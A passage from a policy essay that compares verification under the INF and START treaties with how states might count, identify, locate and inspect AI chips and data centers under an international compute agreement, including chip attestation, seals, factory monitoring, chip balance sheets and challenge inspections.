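Baker warns against treating these rough figures as robust predictions. They also leave out wages and travel, which were a large part of INF's burden. During the baseline inspections alone, the US Air Force flew 54 missions from Frankfurt to Moscow and 31 from Japan to eastern Siberia. Inspecting a sample of 4,650 chips scattered over hundreds of data centers would require many trips to check a few chips each. Choosing the sites first and then taking a larger sample at each would be cheaper.

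The disruption to a single operator looks small, even if each check idles 100 chips for a day, as Baker assumes. Millbrook would lose about 30,000 chip-days to checking 299 chips, or 0.08 percent of its yearly capacity. Avellar and Grunewald likewise expect little trouble from removing chips on request, since data centers already replace broken ones. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate Millbrook would replace some 450 chips a year, so having to remove all 299 sampled chips would add noticeably to its technicians' work.

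Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections highly effective but invasive, and too expensive for routine use. One cheaper option is a live video tour in which an auditor tells staff where to point the camera. They rate this only moderately effective, partly because an operator could use AI to fake the video. Another is to demand that the owner deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. This saves the inspectors a journey and gives the owner little time to bring a chip back from abroad. These deliveries would not reveal undeclared chips at the site, because inspectors can request only chips whose numbers they know.

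### The gap between presence and use

A perfect inspection of Millbrook would confirm that its chips were there and working, but not what they had computed the month before.

INF's negotiators faced a narrower version of this problem because the Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into bases for the SS-25, a longer-range missile that INF allowed. American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20. The SS-25 had one warhead and the SS-20 had three, so they gave off different neutron patterns. In the summer of 1989 an American team took reference readings at one base of each type. Inspectors later measured canisters from the outside and compared the results with those readings. If a reading differed from the reference by more than 50 percent, the hosts had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random for the hosts to open.

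Researchers are looking for similar outside measurements for chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip matches the work its operator has declared. To be useful in a treaty, the method would also have to work across thousands of chips whose operator might be trying to disguise a training run.

Even a reliable reading would soon be out of date. A missile usually stays in its canister after the inspectors leave, but an operator can start a different program within minutes. If Millbrook received a 24-hour visit every month, inspectors would be absent for 97 percent of the year. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that chips keep activity logs for inspectors to analyze. These logs could fill part of the gap, although the inspectors would need a way to tell whether the operator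 had altered them.

START I also went beyond counting objects by requiring each side to share almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with whatever equipment and information the other side needed to read it. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for their draft, which requires continuous on-site verification of how declared clusters use their chips. They expect this to take some combination of inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and monitoring features built into the chips. The precedent is only partial, because missile tests were occasional and the other side could partly observe them for itself, whereas data centers run continuously and indoors.

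Koopmanschap and Barten describe a fuller version, with permanent access for inspectors at first, sensors on power and network cables, and repeat runs of declared work to see whether the results match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers many of the same tools. Such a system would need far more staff than New START's 18 visits a year. INF allowed up to 30 resident inspectors at a missile factory, and 30 at each of 400 data centers would be 12,000 people.

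Much of the equipment is not ready either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that states could start counting chips by their identifiers in less than a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers physical inspection possible now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges that states cannot verify rules about computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. One of its schemes would need purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centers, plus a separate data center that both sides trust to analyze the results without exposing secrets.

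Inspectors can already verify fairly well that chips are not in use. Under the MIRI draft, chips must stay switched off if monitors cannot check what they are computing. A meter on the power supply cable and a seal on the switch would largely confirm that the chips are off, without revealing what they had computed before.

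## Telling one item from another

A count is only reliable if inspectors can tell whether they have seen an item before. Otherwise a state could show them the same missiles first at one base and then at another, or replace a missing missile with a dummy in the right kind of canister. A unique identifier, a mark no other item has, makes both tricks harder because inspectors can ask to see particular missiles.

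### The numbers on the missiles

START I required identifiers only on intercontinental missiles for mobile launchers. Satellites can count silos because they stay in one place, but mobile missiles can be almost anywhere. The State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, an annex to the treaty, defines the identifier as a production number that never repeats. Each side marked its own missiles with its own technology.

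Missiles that existed when the treaty was signed carried an identifying number on the launch canister. Missiles that left the factory later needed one number on the canister and another on the first stage inside it, and the owner had to tell the other side which numbers were paired. Inspectors could usually see only the outer number. When a crew removed a missile from its canister to destroy it, inspectors could also read the inner number and check the pair, which might expose a swap made years earlier.

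Each side reported the numbers when the treaty entered into force and repeated them in its notices of missile movements. Inspectors could read them on most kinds of visit. If a number was out of sight, the owner had to copy it onto a visible part of the surface. At factories with permanent monitoring, the monitors learned each new missile's number before the missile went through the gate.

New START extended the rule to every intercontinental missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the United States planned to use the tail numbers its bombers already had. A missile in a silo or submarine is hard to reach, so its owner had to display a copy of the missile's number on or near the launcher.

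Inspectors could now check the history of each weapon. If a crew moved missile 417 from its silo to a depot on 12 May, for example, the owner had to report the change of status within five days. Inspectors visiting the depot in June could look for number 417, and a team at the missile base could check that it was gone. START I had allowed this only for mobile missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) predicted that identifiers, movement data and visits would let the United States keep track of Russia's mobile missiles even though permanent monitoring at the Votkinsk factory had ended.

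Under this system, an owner could have built and hidden a second missile with the same number as a declared one, and inspectors would have noticed only if they found both. A number displayed beside a silo also did not prove which missile was inside. These weaknesses were tolerable because an extra intercontinental missile is hard to build in secret, whereas a dummy chip needs little more than a circuit board and a sticker.

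### Four ways to identify a chip

| Method | What exists in 2026 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Standard on data center hardware | Inspectors' time, perhaps five minutes a chip |
| Identity key inside the chip | Nvidia supports remote checks on its two newest generations | None for the key itself, but the chip must be running |
| Tamper-evident seal | Ordinary seals can fit a rack | A new seal each time a technician opens the rack |
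| Location check by signal delay | Demonstrated on H100s; part of Nvidia's tracking software | The software is free, but a treaty would need trusted servers near the sites |

Checking printed numbers catches honest mistakes and careless theft. But matching numbers are weak evidence that a state is not cheating, because it could copy stickers at least as well as the alleged smugglers in the Super Micro case did.

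An identity key is a secret number that the manufacturer builds into the chip. To check it, an inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signature that only its key could produce. The inspector then compares the signature with the manufacturer's records. The random number is new each time, so a recorded answer is useless. Nvidia supports this kind of signed report, called attestation, only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

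A correct answer to an inspector's question proves that a device with the key is running somewhere. In a building the state controls, a dummy in the rack could relay the question to the real chip in another city. Inspectors could prevent this by disconnecting the server from all networks first. A state laboratory might also extract a key and copy it to a second device. If the laboratory had to repeat the work for each chip, faking ten would be much easier than faking 10,000, but a design flaw shared by a whole generation of chips would remove that protection.

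Nvidia vouches for its chips' keys, so Chinese officials might also suspect the US government of ordering it to make duplicates, and American officials would have the same worry about Huawei. Manufacturers could give both sides a list of public keys (the half of each key pair that checks signatures) as chips leave the factory. That would stop anyone from inventing new identities later, but it would not rule out two chips with the same key.

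New START used seals on bombers in long-term storage at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona. Within 120 days of entry into force, Russian inspectors could look inside the weapons bays of one bomber of each type and then seal them. On later visits they only had to check from outside that the seals were intact.

Seals would work less well on racks in daily use. Millbrook, the imaginary data center, has 96,000 chips installed in 3,000 racks. If it replaced 9 percent of its chips a year, technicians would open each rack about three times a year and break the seals on roughly half the racks in any 90 days. At the 0.45 percent rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, they would open about 4 percent of the racks in 90 days. Cameras could record each opening, but seals make more sense for spare chips and for halls that are switched off.

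Seals would cost very little compared with a rack of 32 H100s, which is worth about $1 million at 2025 prices. However, a state that controls the building can study a seal in private and practice replacing it. It could also bypass the seal by opening the back of the rack. Inspectors would therefore need seals with random patterns that are hard to copy, photographs of each seal, and a check of the whole enclosure.

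### Measuring where a chip is

A location check measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signed request from a server at a known position. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the response arrives within one millisecond, the chip can be no more than 100 kilometers away, since the signal travels both ways. A slow response is much weaker evidence of distance, because congestion or an indirect cable route could also have caused the delay. Checks from several servers narrow down the chip's location.

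Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates its best accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News. That is about a thousand times coarser than the coordinates in the INF list. The method could show that a chip had left Texas for Malaysia, but not whether it was at Millbrook or at a secret site in the next town.

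An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. To make a distant chip seem close, a state would need a device near the timing server that could answer with the chip's key. Voltgrid News reports that well-resourced adversaries could fake a permitted location. The host state might also control the network and the buildings where the timing servers are kept. A rival government would probably want its own servers, perhaps in its embassy and consulates, though many data centers are far from either.

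Companies have their own reasons to track chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who say Alphabet tracks the location of its AI chips to guard against theft. Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses data from servers and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be.

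On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or what will happen to companies that refuse. It will also keep sending people to customers' sites to check that the hardware is still there.

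### Washington's location bill

In May 2025, eight members of the U.S. House introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make checks on exported chips compulsory (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). One sponsor, the physicist Bill Foster, had told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed.

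The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

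The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would allow periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site instead of location signals, according to a definition quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The Commerce Department would choose the method and have to impose the requirement within a year of the bill becoming law. Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them.

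The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but it was close. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve the move, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

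The same article quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants a tag on every exported chip "so we can tell what country it goes to". Signal delay may be accurate enough to identify the country. But a compute declaration lists individual sites, so it would need more precise locations. It would also have to include chips that never leave the United States and chips that Huawei makes in China, which a law on American exports does not cover.

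### Old chips, repaired boards and scrap

Identifiers distinguish individual chips, even though one H100 can still replace another. With them, Millbrook's entry refers to 100,000 particular chips, and a computer can compare their identifiers with those in every other entry in the register. If the same identifier appears at Millbrook and at a site in Malaysia, at least one entry is wrong, and officials can find that out without visiting either site.

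Older chips weaken this system. Nvidia's attestation does not cover A100s, for example, so inspectors would have to rely on stickers and seals. START I also accepted weaker marks on older missiles, whose first stages did not need a number. Most chips wear out within six years, so the gap should shrink, but in the meantime a cheater would have good reason to prefer older chips.

Repairs can separate a chip's serial number, which is usually printed on its board, from the key inside its processor. If a workshop moves a working processor to another board, the pair no longer matches the register. One remedy, modelled on START I's paired numbers, is to register the board and the key together and require operators to report any repair that separates them. Millbrook has 800 chips away for repair, so some mismatches would be routine, and an operator could pass off a deliberate swap as one of them.

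If owners could simply write chips off, they would have another way to cheat, so Scher and colleagues count a broken chip as working until the coalition's technical body certifies its destruction.

If 20.2 million chips last three to six years each and their owners then scrap them, the technical body would have to certify the destruction of between 9,000 and 18,000 chips every day. INF's inspectors had to account for 2,692 missiles in three years. Watching the destruction of each chip would be impractical, so owners would have to send them in bulk to a limited number of shredding plants with inspectors present.

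Inspectors at the plants would also have difficulty with dead chips, which cannot use their keys to prove their identity. Suppose Millbrook sends 9,000 failed chips a year and 2 percent of them are dummies with genuine stickers. The operator could then keep 180 working chips off the list, eleven times the number the draft allows outside monitored facilities. If a laboratory examined 149 chips chosen at random, it would have a 95 percent chance of receiving at least one dummy. But the operator could send broken H100s from the scrap market instead of dummies, and these would pass the examination unless the laboratory could still read an identifier inside the dead processor.

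## Checking that nothing was left off the list

If a state accurately declares 100 data centers and secretly runs one more, inspectors could visit all 100 and find nothing wrong. To learn about the missing one, the other side needs evidence from outside the list, such as satellite images, factory records or a tip from somebody who works at the hidden site.

### Roofs open within six hours

Like the two START treaties, the *INF Treaty Text* (1987) banned each side from interfering with the other's satellites and from using concealment that would impede verification. The concealment ban exempted normal training, maintenance and shelters, but only within missile deployment areas.

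INF also let either side ask the other to display the missiles at a base for satellites to photograph. This applied to bases for road-mobile missiles with a range above 5,500 kilometers. INF did not ban such missiles, but one of them, the Soviet SS-25, closely resembled the banned SS-20. Within six hours of a request, the other side had to open the roofs of the base's launcher garages and move the missiles and launchers into the open. They stayed there until twelve hours after the request, so a satellite had at least six hours to pass overhead.

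Each side could make six requests a year, each for one base. The right lasted three years at most, and it was useful mainly to the United States, which had no road-mobile missiles of that range for the Soviet Union to check.

Opening the roof of a data center would reveal far less, because a photograph would show rows of cabinets but not how many chips were in them. The ban on concealment is more useful, and Scher and colleagues copy it in their draft treaty. It could stop a government from disguising a data center as a warehouse. But most commercial buildings have solid roofs and few windows for ordinary reasons, so drafters would have to define what counts as concealment.

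### Inspectors at the factory gates

The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled SS-20s and continued to assemble SS-25s after INF banned the SS-20. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. INF therefore allowed portal monitoring, in which American inspectors lived beside the factory and watched its gates. One difference they could look for, according to Harahan, was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 meters on an SS-20 and 3.07 meters on an SS-25, so inspectors had to detect a difference of 20 centimeters inside a closed canister.

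Up to 30 inspectors could watch the plant day and night for up to 13 years, but they could not go inside. They patrolled its 4.7-kilometer perimeter and monitored every truck and railcar that came out. Eight times a year, they could pick a missile and have its canister opened.

Eight openings were a modest deterrent. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles in a year and four of them had been SS-20s, inspectors opening eight at random would have had a 35 percent chance of finding at least one. The United States wanted to check every missile with an X-ray scanner called CargoScan, which measured the second stage through the canister.

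The scanner caused the most serious dispute at Votkinsk. American technicians had it ready in January 1990, but Soviet officials objected to the joint operating procedures, the X-ray safety rules and the plans for storing scans on magnetic tape. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviet side would not let it through the scanner. The railcar stayed in a building in the American compound until 9 March, when Soviet officials took it away unscanned, though they opened the canister when the Americans asked. Two more missiles left unscanned that day.

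Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, who spent five days agreeing on new procedures. The scanner was working by the end of March, 21 months after the first inspectors arrived. INF had authorized the scanner from the start, but the two sides still had to agree on how to use it. A compute agreement that relied on new sensors would need to settle their operating rules before monitoring began.

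The United States did not assemble any missile that resembled a banned one, so Soviet inspectors watched a former Pershing II motor plant in Magna, Utah. Twenty-two of them arrived in July 1988. They observed all of the 400 to 500 vehicles that left the plant each week. They measured cargo with a tape measure and a fixed rod, but only if the vehicle was big enough to carry the first stage of a Pershing II, which was 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters across.

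Both sites needed their own staff and buildings. The Hughes Technical Services Company won a $1.8 million contract to supply up to 23 of the 30 people at Votkinsk, including engineers, linguists and chefs. The US Air Force flew in ten planeloads of cargo in January 1989. The Soviet Union had to pay $1.6 million for its inspectors' housing near Magna, which came with a swimming pool and a tennis court.

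American monitoring at Votkinsk continued under START I, which expired in 2009. The Union of Concerned Scientists explains that the Bush administration had agreed to end the monitoring, and that Russia then refused American requests to restore it under New START. Instead, Russia had to announce each missile 48 hours before it left the plant, which gave the United States time to direct satellites at the gates. Analysts could then follow the missile by its unique identifier. This was much cheaper than keeping 30 people at the plant, but weaker, because a satellite could easily miss an unannounced missile.

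Monitors at one factory could not see what other factories were making. START I therefore allowed suspect-site inspections to look for secret assembly of mobile missiles, but only at three named sites on each side. A government could have evaded these inspections by assembling missiles at a plant that was not on the list. New START dropped the list.

### Missiles that belonged to somebody else

The Soviet Union destroyed 239 SS-23s, a type of shorter-range missile that INF banned. Before signing the treaty, it had supplied dozens more to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The Soviet list did not mention these missiles, and they became known only in early 1990, as communist rule in Eastern Europe was collapsing.

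The treaty's wording made the omission possible. The list covered missiles "possessed by the Parties" on 1 November 1987, and the only parties were the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet government maintained that the missiles belonged to its allies. The US government objected that Soviet negotiators had never mentioned them. In September 1991, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency sent Congress a special report on the case.

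American inspectors visited East Germany and Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1988. They went to the Soviet sites on the list, but the missiles that Moscow had given to the local armies could have been kept elsewhere. American intelligence had not exposed the transfers either.

Companies could do the same with chips through ordinary business deals. Just before the cut-off date for the first declaration, a company could sell 50,000 chips to a partner in a country outside the agreement, then rent them back over the internet. Its government's list would be accurate, and the company would have lost no computing power. To prevent this, an agreement could require states to report large chip exports from the two or three years before the cut-off date, along with their companies' large rentals of chips abroad.

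### Finding a hidden data center

A hidden data center needs electricity, cooling, chips and staff, and each of these can reveal it. Scher and colleagues rate methods that foreign governments or international inspectors could use to find clusters of different sizes, and the table shows some of their ratings. The power figures assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, including cooling.

| | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
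|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power needed | 100 MW | 10 MW | 1 MW | 100 kW | 16 kW |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | No | No |
| Power monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | No | No | No |
| Supply-chain records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
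| Human intelligence and interviews | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

The drafters are relying on judgment rather than tests. They think governments could locate large data centers within days or weeks, are unsure about clusters of 1,000 chips, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

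Satellites can see the substations and transmission lines that supply a large site, and the heat it gives off. A government could bury the power lines, but the digging would be slow and visible. It would do better to hide the chips in a building that already uses a lot of power. In an aluminum smelter that draws 500 megawatts, 10,000 H100s would account for only 2 percent of the load. The drafters therefore suggest sending inspectors to every smelter to check that nobody has converted it.

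Public trackers give some idea of what outsiders can find without spies. Epoch AI, which uses sources such as satellite images and permits, was tracking 86 sites by September 2026 but had not identified where roughly 11 million H100-equivalents were located. Most of those chips are probably not hidden, since the group is still adding sites. But its coverage is thinnest in China, where American officials would need it most.

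An independent list like this can test a declaration. If a declaration left out 5 percent of sites at random, there would be only about a 1 percent chance that it still included all 86 sites on the list. Finding all 86 would therefore be good evidence against careless omissions. It would be much weaker evidence against deliberate ones, because a government would hide the sites that outsiders were least likely to find.

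Purchases can reveal sites that look ordinary from above. A data center needs specialized cooling, switches and electrical equipment as well as chips, so its suppliers may know where it is. A state could spread the orders among several front companies, but more people would then have to keep the secret.

### Watching the chip factories

Monitoring chip production avoids having to search a whole country. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, monitors would follow each new AI chip from the factory until its owner installed it in a declared data center. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The agreement's council could also cap yearly production to prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing.

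The monitors would cover five steps:

1. A logic factory, usually one of TSMC's, makes the processors. Probably only two or three plants use the process behind most AI chips.
2. A memory factory makes the high-bandwidth memory.
3. A packaging plant joins the processors to the memory.
4. Technicians test the finished chips.
5. A server maker installs them in machines.

INF's method would have to change to work at these plants. Inspectors at Magna could ignore most of the traffic because few vehicles were large enough to carry a rocket stage, but a month's output of AI chips could leave a factory in boxes no bigger than those for phone chips, which some of the same factories make. Packaging plants may be the best place to watch, because a finished AI chip is easy to recognize by its large amount of high-bandwidth memory.

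Monitors could also check companies' records against each other. An H100 has one processor and five stacks of memory, so a million H100s require five million stacks. If memory makers had delivered 5.5 million stacks for them, the extra half million would be enough for another 100,000 chips. Some of the difference might be spare stock or waste, but the packaging company would have to account for it.

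Defective chips are a harder problem. Suppose a factory makes a million processors and reports that 30 percent failed their tests. If only 28 percent failed, the factory has 20,000 working processors recorded as scrap. Counting boxes at the gate would not reveal this, so monitors would have to watch the tests or run some themselves, and make sure that the factory destroyed the rejects.

Getting inspectors into chip plants is also politically difficult. Many of the most important plants are in Taiwan, which Beijing does not recognize as a state, so an agreement led by the United States and China would need a way to admit inspectors there. China also has a growing chip industry. American officials can ask Nvidia for its records, but for chips made in China they would depend on inspectors in Chinese factories.

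Production monitoring also would not cover the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents already sold. Most of these would wear out within six years of the start of monitoring. Until then, a government could build a secret cluster from these older chips.

### A balance sheet for chips

Factory records can be used to check a country's entire declaration. The chips it had at the start of the year, plus those it made and imported, minus those it exported and destroyed, should equal the number it declares at the end. Here is the calculation for an imaginary country:

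| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 9,000,000 |
| Plus production | 400,000 |
| Plus imports | 2,100,000 |
| Minus exports | 300,000 |
| Minus certified destruction | 1,200,000 |
| **Expected stock on 31 December** | **10,000,000** |
| Declared stock | 9,900,000 |
| **Missing** | **100,000** |

The gap of 100,000 chips is 1 percent, but it is enough to fill Millbrook, the imaginary data center of earlier examples. A 1 percent error in the 826 intermediate-range missiles that the Soviet Union declared under INF would have been about eight missiles. If these were SS-20s, they could have carried 24 warheads, a serious but small addition to the Soviet arsenal.

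Nuclear inspectors use similar accounts and call the difference "material unaccounted for". They have to accept some measurement error because small amounts of plutonium get stuck in a processing plant's pipes and filters. Chips can be counted individually, so in principle the accounts could balance exactly. If the accounts included serial numbers, inspectors could also identify the missing 100,000 chips and ask who had bought them.

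Other countries' records would make some entries hard to falsify. If a country claimed to have imported 2 million chips when it had imported 2.1 million, the exporters' figures would contradict it. But it could falsify its production and destruction figures without any foreign company noticing, so inspectors would need to watch the chips being made and destroyed.

The opening stock would be the largest source of error. A 2 percent error in that figure would be 180,000 chips, compared with 21,000 for a 1 percent error in imports. Smuggling makes the error worse for China, because the low and high ends of Scher and colleagues' estimate of smuggled H100s are 900,000 chips apart.

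A chip missing from the first total would also be missing from every later one, and the accounts would still appear to balance. Better records of new chips would not reveal the omission, which would matter until the chip wore out or became too slow to be useful.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. Part of it examines how to detect undeclared clusters, both in secret data centers and in hidden parts of known ones. A verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a government that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect.

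The study proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own. The table shows how each would address hidden clusters.

| Layer | Answer to hidden clusters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips refuse to run work that breaks the rules | Current features are probably not secure enough |
| Devices that record network traffic | Tamper-proof servers that refuse prohibited work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
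| Sensors for power and other physical signals | Random checks on who has each chip, from factory to scrapyard | Existing chips are hard to trace |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report a secret cluster | Participants may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Staff contradict each other or give something away | Participants may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

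Network recorders and power sensors only show what happens in data centers that inspectors already know about, so the study pairs them with tamper-proof servers and random ownership checks. These two could be swapped, since neither depends on the recorders or sensors. Chips that block prohibited work would make a hidden cluster much less useful, but someone would first have to find the factories that made them, and millions of older chips might need replacing.

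The layers that rely on people could start soonest. In a whistleblower program, inspectors would regularly meet employees in person, so that employers could not easily silence them. The study suggests anonymous reporting and financial rewards. Scher and colleagues' draft would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The drafters warn, however, that governments may see cash rewards as paying people to betray their country.

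The more people know about a violation, the more likely it is that someone will report it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If 300 people knew of a secret project and each independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 95 percent. With 30 people, it would be 26 percent. The real chances could be much lower, because a government would choose its most loyal staff and watch them closely.

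According to the study, automation could reduce the number of people a secret project needs. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so author lists from 2023 and 2024 probably overstate how many researchers such a project would need today. It would still need builders, electricians and technicians, who do not appear on those lists.

The study classes satellite images, public information and inspections of suspected sites as supplements, because a determined government could evade all three by putting a data center underground or underwater, or by splitting the work among many small clusters. Scher and colleagues rate satellites and inspections more highly, but the two assessments are compatible. Satellites may be very good at finding an ordinary large data center and still miss one that a government has worked hard to hide. Hiding it would also create new risks of discovery.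 For example, few companies have experience building data centers underwater, and any of their employees could report the contract.

The study considers only computations that run on thousands of chips for several months, so its optimistic assessment of the six layers does not cover the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

### The case for challenge inspections

None of these methods would usually prove that a building contains a secret cluster. A satellite might show an unexplained substation, or an electrician might describe a windowless hall, but inspectors would have to go inside to be sure. A challenge inspection lets them enter sites that are not on the list. START I's suspect-site inspections were much more limited, and governments have often been wary of broader inspections because they would have to accept them too. In 1987 the United States proposed inspections of any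 suspected site under INF, then backed away when officials considered what Soviet inspectors might ask to see in America.

Scher and colleagues' draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. The inspected country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. During that time, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected country and the country that requested the visit must approve the team's members.

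An operator could empty a fairly large site in 24 hours if nobody were watching. At 15 minutes a server, 13 crews could remove about 1,250 servers, holding 10,000 chips, in that time. The searches at the exits would make that much harder. Even if the chips got out, the operator would have to explain the cooling equipment and 10-megawatt power supply left behind. A cluster of 100 chips would need only 13 servers, which fit in a van, and would leave much less evidence.

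Twenty visits would be useful only if earlier evidence had narrowed the search. If a secret cluster could be in any of 2,000 warehouses, 20 random visits would have a 1 percent chance of finding it. If a whistleblower or power records reduced the list to 40, the chance would rise to 50 percent. The visits would also discourage cheating at sites that were never visited, since an operator could not know which buildings inspectors would choose.

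A serious flaw in the draft, however, is that every challenge inspection needs the Executive Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, where the other would most want to look.

The drafters modeled the inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty's stronger rule, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The rule went untested in the convention's first 25 years because no state requested such an inspection. A two-member council could adapt it by letting an inspection proceed unless both members objected.

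## Deciding who receives the data and what stays secret

A list that helps inspectors find a missile base would also help someone attack it. The missile treaties limited this risk by having each government send its data directly to the other and by restricting what the recipient could publish. A compute declaration would need tighter rules, because much of the data would be the business secrets of companies with competitors in the recipient's country.

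### What each side could publish

The published INF treaty included the list of missiles and the coordinates of their bases. The two sides were about to destroy all the listed missiles, so the locations would soon matter less. START I let both sides keep thousands of weapons, and its negotiators were more careful about disclosure.

Under the treaty text published by the US Department of State, either government could release the photographs and all the September 1990 data in the memorandum, including the other side's. Coordinates and site diagrams went into a separate agreement that neither government published. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements* explains that the Soviet side requested the secrecy, and that such information about American facilities was normally unclassified. The Senate received the full text and a classified analysis.

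START I's coordinates were also less precise than INF's. The U.S. State Department's *Annex J Other Requirements* generally called for them to the nearest minute, about 1.9 kilometers of latitude. The parties added seconds if two similar-looking sites were within a minute of each other. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, the six-monthly updates left out coordinates, which each side kept current under the separate agreement.

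The parties agreed in May 1994 on rules for publishing notifications. The U.S. State Department's *Annex 1 Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* barred each side from ever releasing the other's original messages, any coordinates, or anyone's name or passport number. It also permanently barred the release of some other information, such as the identifiers of mobile missiles and reports that a party had accidentally lost a weapon. Each side could release most other information three months after the activity ended, but the sender could extend that wait for as long as it liked for the movements of mobile missiles.

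A three-month delay in releasing locations works well for things that move, because an attacker gains little from knowing where a missile was three months ago. It could protect a shipment of chips from thieves in the same way, but it would not protect a data center, which stays in the same place.

New START was more restrictive. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* confirms that each side could publish its own data but needed the other's agreement to publish anything else, except national totals.

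| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Other side's list of weapons by base | Releasable; updates after three months | Only if both sides agreed |
| A side's own list | Releasable | Releasable |
| National totals for both sides | Releasable | Releasable |
| Coordinates and site diagrams | Secret unless both sides agreed | Secret unless both sides agreed |
| Unique identifiers | Secret for mobile missiles | Secret unless both sides agreed |

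The first joint fact sheet under New START, in 2011, contained only three totals for each country. Kristensen, in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, called this a potentially significant step back in transparency. Russia had 521 deployed missiles and bombers, down from 630 in START I's final figures, but outsiders could no longer see which types it had cut. The United States went on to publish detailed figures for its own forces, but Kristensen later reported that it had accepted a Russian demand during the negotiations to stop releasing Russia's.

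Even the totals alone were useful to outsiders. Kristensen could see from the fact sheet that his estimate of 534 deployed Russian missiles and bombers was only 13 too high. The parties to a compute agreement could likewise publish each country's total in H100-equivalents and keep the site entries secret. Epoch AI and others could compare the totals with their own estimates, and countries outside the agreement would learn roughly how much computing capacity the parties had.

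### Why the shipyards stayed closed

START I's negotiators kept some places out of the inspection system. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* gives two reasons for listing submarines in overhaul at their home bases instead of at the shipyards. Shipyards contained sensitive equipment that their owners could not adequately protect during an inspection, and satellites could generally track the submarines.

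A submarine in a shipyard stayed on the list, so neither side could use the exclusion to hide submarines from the count. START I also banned underground facilities that missile submarines could enter, which helped keep the submarines visible from above.

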